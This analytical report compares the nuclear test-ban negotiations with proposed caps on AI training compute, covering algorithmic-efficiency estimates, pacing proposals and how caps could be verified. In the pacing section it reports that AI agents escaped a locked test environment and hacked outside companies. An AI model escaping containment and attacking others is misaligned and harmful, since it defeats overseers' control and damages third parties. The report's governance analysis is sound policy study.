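The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. When Russia signed the treaty, it had gone longer without a test than any other nuclear power except India. But a leaked memo of February 1992 had shown that President Yeltsin was willing to resume testing, and he extended the moratorium only after campaigners publicised the memo.

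In the treaty talks, Russia wanted the ban to exempt explosions of up to ten tons or, by Bell's account, "tens of tons". Even ten tons was about 5,000 times the American limit. Such tests could have partly made up for Russian laboratories' poorer equipment.

Computers were a particular weakness for Russia. In *Export Controls*, Harold Johnson (1997) testified for Congress's auditing office that Russian weapons laboratories probably had no computer faster than about 3,500 million theoretical operations per second, the measure used in American export rules. In the summer of 1996, the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, asked Washington to discuss the sale of a machine more than six times as fast, at 22,275 million. He said it would help maintain the Russian stockpile.

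Russia signed the treaty in September 1996 without an answer it could rely on. In October the American government turned down Russian attempts to buy similar machines, according to *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997). Mikhailov announced the following January that Russia had obtained American computers anyway. Russian officials said one of them, from IBM, was ten times as powerful as anything Russia had used before. IBM's Russian business had sold 16 computers that September and another in November, the Arms Control Association (1998) reported. The computers therefore arrived too late to give Russia much of a substitute for testing before it signed.

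Russian officials said that American negotiators had promised them supercomputers in return for signing, which the Clinton administration denied. An October 1995 plan, now in the Clinton Presidential Library, shows that the administration intended to offer some help. Scientists from the two countries could work together on lasers, pulsed power and the ageing of materials, but only after the treaty had been signed. The work had to be unclassified and have no direct application to weapons design. The plan does not mention supplying computers, but it helps explain why the Russians expected more than they received.

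Yeltsin endorsed a zero-yield ban at a summit with Clinton on 23 October 1995. His diplomats did not formally accept it until May 1996, when they listed six conditions that closely resembled Clinton's safeguards, including a stewardship programme and the right to withdraw. Russia was still trying to buy the computers for simulation at the time.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, the year after the US Senate rejected it. It withdrew its ratification in November 2023 and is now, like the United States, a signatory that has not ratified. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Moscow blames Washington for the treaty's failure to take effect. Neither the ratification nor the withdrawal fits the idea that acceptance depends on simulation. Russia ratified only a few years after pleading for computers, and it withdrew after 23 more years in which to improve them.

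### China: the last of the five to stop

In June 1993, before the talks began, Chinese representatives pointed out that the United States had carried out about 1,000 tests and China only 38, according to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists. They argued that other countries might have their own reasons to test and that the Americans should not set the timetable alone. China carried out seven more tests between then and July 1996. It had promised a treaty "no later than 1996", and its diplomats often reminded their colleagues that they did not want one before 1996 either.

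China insisted that the treaty prohibit any weapon test that released nuclear energy. The Acronym Institute explained that China did so because it feared it lacked the technology for the tiny hydronuclear tests that the United States and Britain wanted to keep. If the treaty did allow small tests, China was expected to ask for a yield limit of around 500 tons.

China also wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as mining. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a large developing country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology forever. Almost every other delegation objected, because a device for a "peaceful" explosion is essentially the same as a bomb. Many diplomats assumed China would eventually trade the demand for something else and grew worried when it did not.

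In June 1996 Canada helped China draft a compromise on civil nuclear explosions. The treaty bans them, but a conference that reviews the treaty may consider allowing them if a member asks. That conference would have to agree by consensus, and a second conference would then have to amend the treaty, also by consensus. Any country present could block the request at either stage, so China had no realistic prospect of being allowed an explosion.

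China signed on the first day, although Sha complained that the treaty contained no promise by the nuclear powers not to use their weapons first, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account published by Stanford University, attributes the decision to China's need for a peaceful environment to develop its economy, its wish to follow the international trend towards arms control, and its limited requirements for nuclear weapons. It adds that China would keep its weapons reliable without testing, but does not describe a programme for doing so.

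According to several reports, China had help. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999) cites a *New York Times* report that the American defence secretary, William Perry, offered China simulation technology in 1994 if it would sign. Ghose, the Indian negotiator, had heard that Washington agreed to give China data from non-explosive tests. A congressional committee later concluded that China "may have" acquired secret American weapons codes, according to the National Institute for Public Policy. The first two reports are second-hand and the third is only a suspicion. Even if all three are correct, China would have had to check foreign codes against its own 45 tests.

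### Whether a strong substitute was necessary

The table compares the six countries as they stood when the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The last column lists what has happened since.

| Country | Tests by September 1996 | Simulation ability in 1996 | Last test before then | What it sought in the talks | Signature and ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,054 | The strongest, though most new machines were unfinished | September 1992 | Up to 4 pounds, then zero from August 1995 | Signed; Senate rejected ratification in 1999 |
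| France | 210 | Programme just starting, with data from a final test series | January 1996 | 100 to 300 tons, then zero from August 1995 | Signed; ratified in 1998 |
| Britain | 45 | Some, with close ties to American laboratories | November 1991 | About 45 kilograms and occasional safety tests, then zero from September 1995 | Signed; ratified in 1998 |
| Russia | 715 | Weak computers but a large archive of tests | October 1990 | At least 10 tons, then zero | Signed; ratified in 2000; withdrew ratification in 2023 |
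| China | 45 | No known programme comparable to the American one | July 1996 | Zero for weapon tests, but a right to civil explosions | Signed; has not ratified |
| India | 1 | Very little | May 1974 | A ban that covered laboratory work, and a timetable for disarmament | Has not signed; tested in 1998 |

Russia and China signed the ban without a strong substitute for testing, so governments did not need one to sign. Having one did not guarantee ratification either, since the United States has the best substitute and still has not ratified.

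China and India both had weak simulation and both complained that the treaty favoured more advanced countries, but only China signed. China had conducted 45 tests and was a recognised nuclear power, while India had conducted one test and had no such status. What each country had already gained from testing explains their different decisions better than what it could simulate.

Some evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim. France and China kept testing until shortly before they signed, and Russia held out longer than the United States for an exemption for small explosions. Countries with poorer substitutes for testing seem to have wanted more data or more exemptions before accepting a ban. But if the treaty mainly froze the American lead, countries that were behind would also have hurried to finish their tests. Russia fits neither account well, because it had poor computers but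 conducted no final series of tests.

American officials evidently believed that a substitute for testing would help other governments accept the ban. They offered simulations to France, an ally, and strictly limited scientific cooperation to Russia, a former enemy, although a leading country would normally prefer its rivals to have no substitute. Russia signed without the computers it most wanted, which suggests that other considerations mattered more than the computers.

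Diplomatic pressure was one reason other nuclear powers accepted the ban. The inequality used earlier includes what a country gains from its rivals' restraint but omits what it would lose by refusing in other ways, such as in trade, aid or reputation. Suppose testing is worth 60 to a country and simulation can replace only a quarter of that. Ignoring the cost of the simulation, the country loses 45 by accepting a ban. If its rivals' restraint is worth 40, it refuses. If refusing would also lose it 10 in trade, aid or reputation, it accepts, because refusing would then lose it 50 in total. France suffered this kind of loss through boycotts, and China did when Japan partly suspended its aid.

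Their final series of tests made further explosions less valuable to France and China, even if their simulations were still poor. The 1998 tests may later have had the same effect for India.

Simpler weapons could also make a ban easier to accept, since heavy warheads with wide margins for error need less testing or simulation. This may have helped China, which wanted a small force for retaliation, accept the ban. Arnett, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also judged that improving missiles and other delivery systems had become more important than improving warheads. But Chinese designs are secret, so this account of China's reasoning is a guess.

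Signing may also have been a smaller commitment than it appears. Because the treaty could not take effect without India, the signatories could expect to wait years before it fully bound them. If the American accusations of secret tests are correct, Russia and China have not accepted zero yield in practice, and their weaker substitutes for testing might be part of the reason.

Six countries are too few to separate these influences, and they did not decide independently. The American moratorium helped keep France and Russia from testing in 1993 and left Britain without a test site. France and the United States announced support for a zero-yield ban on consecutive days, and Russia then copied Clinton's conditions. The public record is also more complete for the United States. It includes Clinton's letter to Yeltsin and Hecker's account of what the American laboratory directors told General Shalikashvili,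 but no comparable record of what Russian or Chinese weapons scientists told their leaders before their countries signed.

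## How much AI progress could continue under a compute cap

The faster algorithmic efficiency rises, the more it could make up for a cap on compute. Estimates of its growth range from about 1.6 to 60 times a year. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer needs only a third as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same performance.

### Estimates from past models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Much later work starts from this figure. The paper draws on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model generally predicts better if it has more training data and more parameters,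 the adjustable numbers that it learns. The researchers fitted a formula in which data and parameters count for more each year, and treated the yearly increase as the effect of better methods.

The study's estimates imply a gain of about 22,000 times over nine years, though the data did not directly show one that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it contributed more. The formula also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, discussed a criticism of this assumption in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. He conceded that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

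Single benchmarks are a poor guide to long-run progress because new models soon get almost everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability. It estimates the contribution of compute alone by comparing large and small versions of Meta's Llama models, which share a training method within each generation. It attributes the rest of the progress among leading models to better methods. Its central estimate for this gain is sixfold a year, but estimates from different Llama generations ranged from 1 to 50 times a year.

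They also calculated how fast models would improve if training compute stayed constant, which is close to the situation under a cap. Leading models had been gaining about 0.55 points a year on the new scale, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half as much.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants strict limits on AI development, has the highest estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the smallest training run to reach each level of capability and finds that the compute required fell about 60-fold a year. This rate measures how fast developers catch up with what a model can already do. They can copy known methods or train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), but a developer at the frontier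 has no better model to learn from.

People close to the subject give figures in between. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's own best guess in the newsletter is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. His figure includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

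### Savings that grow with scale

Most of these estimates assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without particular innovations. The most important was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, which replaced an older network called the LSTM. In the smallest comparison, the transformer and later refinements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9.

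The saving grew as the models improved, and at a more demanding level of performance the modern transformer needed 29 times less compute than the LSTM. Extrapolating to the compute available in 2023, the researchers estimated that the switch to the early transformer gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data, worked out in 2022, added a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the total 3,360-fold gain, which is equivalent to a gain of about 2.1 times a year.

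Ho points out that the researchers extrapolated from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs that used about 100,000 times more. He still thinks the dependence on scale is real and important.

If the efficiency gains from better methods grow with the size of the training run, a cap would stop some of the progress that past estimates credit to those methods. Suppose a technique makes training 10 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP, 20 times at 10²³ and 40 times at 10²⁴. A developer that makes its runs ten times larger each year doubles its efficiency each year, even if nobody invents anything new. If a cap holds its runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, it keeps the factor of 40 but gets no further gain from the technique. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that the apparent gains of the past would have been much smaller if compute had not grown.

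Two studies of small models avoid this problem by holding scale fixed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year. Over the period, better data improved it 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold.

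The other study, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, uses a public contest in which entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Gundlach found that the results implied a gain of about 1.6 times a year since 2019. Entrants cannot change the data, so this figure leaves out what Patel and Han found to be the larger source of progress.

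| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, with better data and recipes | 1.57 times | 4 times |
| Gundlach | Small models, with the same data | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Major innovations to 2023, at growing scale | 2.1 times | 9 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models | 2.7 times | 20 times |
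| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models on many benchmarks | 6 times | 216 times |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Ho's best guess, with post-training | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with known capabilities | 60 times | 216,000 times |

The low figures best match the conditions of a cap because the scale does not change. But a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is 100,000 times smaller than one of 10²⁴, and neither small-scale study includes post-training, which has produced many of the recent gains. The high figures include more of what developers do, but some of the progress they include depends on growing compute or on larger models to copy.

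### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP for three years

Suppose a law forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP for three years. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 12 months, then by the end of the three years a run at the cap can achieve what would have taken 8 times as much compute at the start. The multiple is about 23 if the compute needed halves every 8 months, and 512 if it halves every 4 months.

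Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, an uncapped developer would have 125 times as much compute after three years. Gains from better methods would multiply that increase.

| Compute needed halves every | Gain under the cap | A capped run is then worth | Gain without a cap | Share of doublings kept |
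|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 times | 30% |
| 8 months | 23 times | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,800 times | 39% |
| 4 months | 512 times | 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 64,000 times | 56% |

The last column counts doublings because, on the scale Ho and Denain's team built, capability rises by roughly the same amount each time compute doubles. With an eight-month halving time, the capped developer gets 4.5 doublings in three years instead of about 11.5, so its models would improve at about two-fifths of the former pace.

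Training compute might have grown more slowly even without a cap. Epoch AI estimates that developers have little reason to train a model for more than about nine months, and that leading runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The largest laboratories have also been expanding faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which they cannot do indefinitely. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If training compute grew at that rate, it would rise 16-fold in three years, and the capped developer in the middle row would keep 53 per cent of the doublings.

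A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also set the leading developers back at first. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the cap. At the rates in the table, better methods would make up that difference in about three, six or nine years.

Developers could shorten this if the law let them keep their existing models. An early experiment in distillation produced a language model with 97 per cent of its teacher's ability for 3 per cent of the compute. A capped developer might therefore recover much of its old capability quickly, at a rate closer to MIRI's. Distillation would be much less help in surpassing the teacher, so progress could slow sharply once the developer had regained its earlier capability.

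Because of the same gains, a government that wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every eight months, the government would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²² FLOP after three years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that enforcement could eventually become infeasible.

### Whether the search for better methods needs compute

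Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a new method works, so a cap could slow the improvements that are supposed to make up for it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out how much compute the original researchers had used. Nine needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. About half of the 36 could still have been developed with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with only the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

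But the experiments are getting larger. Excluding methods that needed almost no compute, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this continues, the median project will use 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Barnett added up the compute for all the training runs in each paper, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on any single run would still permit most such projects, but the same cap on a laboratory's total research would stop about half of them.

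Barnett's totals are probably too low, since they leave out failed experiments, later full-scale tests of methods, and research that companies kept secret. But scientists with less compute would use it more carefully and might look for methods that suit small models.

A count of methods also treats them all as equally valuable. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that innovations that work without large amounts of compute improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times, but that the most powerful innovations depended on compute. Still, a method that needs large amounts of compute to be useful can be discovered without them. The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of the cap in the example.

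A laboratory under a compute cap could still overlook an advance as important as the transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and their coauthors warn that researchers may drop a method whose advantage grows with scale because it may look unimpressive in a small experiment. But the opposite mistake, adopting a method that works in small models and fails in large ones, would become less of a problem, because a developer that could never train above 10²⁴ FLOP could test a method at the largest scale it would ever use.

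### Compute used after training

A limit on training compute would not restrict how much compute a model uses to answer a question. Since September 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho's newsletter cites an estimate that the first such models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. Reasoning models also cost more to run.

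OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 was still about 0.56 points better on the Rosetta Stone scale, a full year's normal progress. Epoch AI did not expect GPT-6 to use less compute again, so this may have been a one-off gain from a new kind of training.

Running a model is also becoming more efficient. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attributed a factor of about three to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. More recently, Epoch AI reported in *Publications* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.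 Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

A developer under a training cap could use these savings for longer reasoning or more agents. A cap on hardware would be stricter, because the developer would have to divide the same chips among training, research and serving customers.

### AI systems that do research

AI could also speed up the search for better methods. AI companies say that it already helps their own research, but they publish different statistics that are hard to compare. According to outside data from Epoch AI, people working on the code of Codex, OpenAI's coding system, completed very-high-effort contributions on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This is a sign that AI makes programmers more productive, but writing more code does not necessarily mean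 finding better algorithms.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. For this to happen, AI systems would have to take over more kinds of research task quickly enough that the remaining human work did not hold back progress. They would also have to do more work per unit of computing power, because the hardware could otherwise support only a fixed amount of AI labour. Good ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of total research effort would have to more than double this efficiency. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling multiplies efficiency by 2.1, which is barely enough.

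Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across the published estimates. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability that progress would keep accelerating. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, which a cap would restrict, so it probably overstates how easily progress could accelerate under a cap.

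The time experiments take limits how much AI can speed up research. If researchers spend half their time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for training runs to finish, AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the speed of research. That would still make a large difference in the three-year example, because the compute needed would halve every four months instead of every eight, and the capped developer's gain would rise from 23 times to 512 times.

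Other limits could reduce the speed-up. The economist Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. AI systems also need suitable training data, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage would slow the acceleration without stopping it.

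### How methods reach rivals

The more of a leader's better methods its rivals can copy, the less those methods preserve its advantage under a cap. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's size, date and developer to separate the effects of compute, shared methods and company-specific methods.

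Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. Shared methods improved efficiency by 7.5 times over the period, but differences between companies were sometimes much larger. Nvidia and Microsoft, the most efficient, each needed about 60 times less compute than a typical small developer, while DeepSeek needed only 2.3 times less. These figures exclude reasoning models and are rough, partly because the researchers relied on outside estimates of the compute used for many secret models.

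If every developer had to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, the leaders could no longer stay ahead by using more compute, and private methods would matter more. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a company whose methods are twice as efficient as a rival's is eight months ahead. A 60-fold advantage would put it almost four years ahead, if it could keep its methods secret for that long and they worked equally well in larger models.

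The evidence on how long secrets last is indirect. Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume, but they calculate only one average for each company over the whole period, which cannot show how quickly rivals closed a gap. On the Rosetta Stone scale, the ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of one another, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. We cannot infer from this gap how fast methods alone had spread, because the models' developers also had large amounts of compute.

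DeepSeek is a better example of a developer catching up with less compute. It came close to the performance of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Ho thinks rapid progress in methods helps explain this, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. Published research helped the company. DeepSeek's own researchers had developed only five of the 17 methods that Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3.

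Rivals can use a published method as soon as they have adapted it to their own systems. An unpublished method takes longer to reach them, but if they have access to the leader's model, they can use distillation to copy some of the method's results without learning how it works. The leader could prevent this by using the model only for its own research instead of selling it to the public.

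## Whether the test-ban case carries over to compute caps

No leading AI developer or government had accepted a compute cap by early December 2026. The heads of several large AI companies have backed a looser idea called pacing, which means slowing progress enough for safety work to keep up. The test-ban case can therefore only help predict how developers would respond to a cap. That prediction depends on how closely improving algorithms under a cap would resemble stewardship under the test ban.

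### What developers have backed instead

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

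Dario Amodei of Anthropic did ask for one in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

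Amodei was more specific in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

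These measures limit when a company may train or use a model, not how much compute it may use. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came closer to a cap when he suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Developers could use better algorithms to get around a compute cap but not this limit, because better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does.

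Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

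AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). That may change in January, when the Democrats take control of Congress. But Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work, though a compute cap is at least definite because it is a number.

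### How cap proposals treat algorithmic research

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. By itself, such a ban limits one source of AI progress and leaves better algorithms legal.

MIRI wants to limit both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop anyone building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It sets these limits on training:

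| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve and monitor the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify.

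Scher and colleagues wrote that restricting research is normally a bad idea but that a cap would not last without it. The limit on unmonitored chips, 16 H100s, shows why. Together those chips can carry out about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so even at full speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years it would have fallen 27-fold, and the same chips could train an equally capable model in 27 days. To keep the original protection, the agreement would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to less than one. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if possible.

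They also worried that a sudden advance could make the limits obsolete with little warning. They cited an estimate that the transformer alone had reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years' progress at the usual rate.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed something between these two approaches. Under their plan, a company could use no more than 15 per cent of its compute to make AI more capable, whether through training or experiments on new algorithms. Researchers could think about any method they liked, but they would have less compute to test it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimated that this would delay an explosion in AI capability by a year if companies began in January 2027, and said they were not very confident in any detail of the plan.

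Auditors would have to check how each company used its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argued that almost any limit on AI research needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

### The dilemma over algorithms

Developers give up less under a cap that leaves algorithms free, but such a cap also restrains them less. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example, because the company postponed a training run but continued its research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The 14-day wait slows research directly, and the group estimated that keeping to it throughout would postpone the full automation of AI research by about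 two weeks. These figures come from a model built by people who want a much longer slowdown, and Lifland thought the first was slightly too low. Developers would also give up more under a cap lasting several years than in a six-week delay, because the training runs they had to forgo would keep growing.

If the cap also restricted algorithms, it would slow AI much more, but developers would have to stop most of their research. Amodei's objections to a pause would then apply to the cap. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The test-ban negotiators faced the same choice about whether to restrict research, and they left laboratory work legal although India had asked them to ban it.

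The inequality used for the test ban shows that leaving algorithms out of a cap will not always persuade leading developers to accept it. Suppose, in an invented example, that unlimited compute is worth 100 to the leading developer, and that stopping its rivals completely would be worth 80. If the cap ended all progress, the leader would lose 100 to gain 80, so it would refuse. If better algorithms can replace 40 per cent of what extra compute delivers, the leader loses only 60. But its rivals also keep 40 per cent of their progress, so their restraint is worth only 48 to the leader. It refuses again, because the permitted research has reduced its loss and its gain in the same proportion.

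Leaving algorithms free can change the leader's decision in two situations. The first is when the leader has better algorithms than its rivals. If its algorithms replace 60 per cent of what extra compute delivers, while the rivals' still replace 40 per cent, the leader loses 40 and gains 48, so it accepts the cap. The second is when accepting the cap brings a benefit that does not depend on rivals, such as avoiding a harsher law. If that benefit is worth 15, the leader would accept a cap that leaves algorithms free, because it would lose 60 and gain 63, but refuse one that also restricts them, because it would lose 100 and gain 95.

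In 1995, the United States had a better substitute for nuclear testing than any other country, and a zero-yield ban also helped it preserve the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Keeping an ability and increasing it

Stewardship has mainly kept old warheads working, whereas better algorithms increase what a developer can do with the same compute. Stewardship would have had a similar effect if it had multiplied the explosive yield of a given amount of plutonium several times over every year.

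Permission to keep using existing models is a closer counterpart to stewardship, because it preserves an ability developers already have. MIRI's agreement would allow this but prohibit research on better algorithms. It therefore resembles the test ban India asked for, which would have let the nuclear powers keep their weapons for the time being but not improve them in the laboratory.

This difference weakens the parallel more than any other. The test ban could permit laboratory work and still prevent most of what it was meant to prevent, because large changes to a warhead's nuclear parts remained risky without an explosion. Under a compute cap, a developer can find out whether a model trained below the cap works by using it, and does not need a training run above the cap to do so.

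### What inspectors could see

A compute cap would be harder to verify than a ban on large nuclear explosions, because a training run produces no seismic signal. Verification is probably still possible, because a large run needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few companies make. Scher and colleagues propose finding the chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections, then giving inspectors physical access to them.

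Algorithmic research is much harder to detect, since it may involve only a few people and a modest number of chips. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors could also check the training runs they monitor for unfamiliar methods, which would be evidence of secret research. These measures might catch a large programme at a known company, but a government would have a good chance of hiding a small one.

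A ban on algorithmic research would be hard to verify, which is a reason to leave the research legal, as it was for simulation in 1996. But secret algorithmic research would make a compute cap harder to enforce, whereas secret simulation did not make nuclear explosions harder to detect. A violator with better algorithms could reach a dangerous capability with fewer chips, so inspectors could count every large cluster correctly and still miss the violation.

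A country could also break out of a cap more quickly than the United States could resume nuclear testing, because a government with enough chips could begin a prohibited training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but decided not to propose destroying the chips, because people could use them for permitted work. Being able to leave so quickly would make it easier for a leading country to join the agreement, but the country would also have less reason to trust that its rivals would stay.

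### Who would keep an advantage

The test ban preserved the American lead in test data, but a compute cap would take away much of the American lead in AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and argued that this is its real advantage, rather than a few months' lead in research. If efficiency triples each year, nine times the compute gives the same advantage as two years of better methods.

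The kind of cap determines how much of this advantage the United States would lose. An equal limit on each country's hardware would remove all of it. A limit on single training runs would stop the United States from training larger models than China, but American companies could still run more experiments and serve more customers. Parrack thinks the United States could accept a slowdown because it would still have more compute, but that argument does not apply to an equal limit on hardware. Amodei proposes waiting periods and continued controls on chip exports to China, which would leave the American advantage in place.

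Algorithms also spread more easily than weapons codes, which are of limited use to a country with few test results. A company that stole a training method could test it on its own chips. Westover (2026) pointed out in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that such thefts could do harm even if the company that found the method never built a dangerous model with it.

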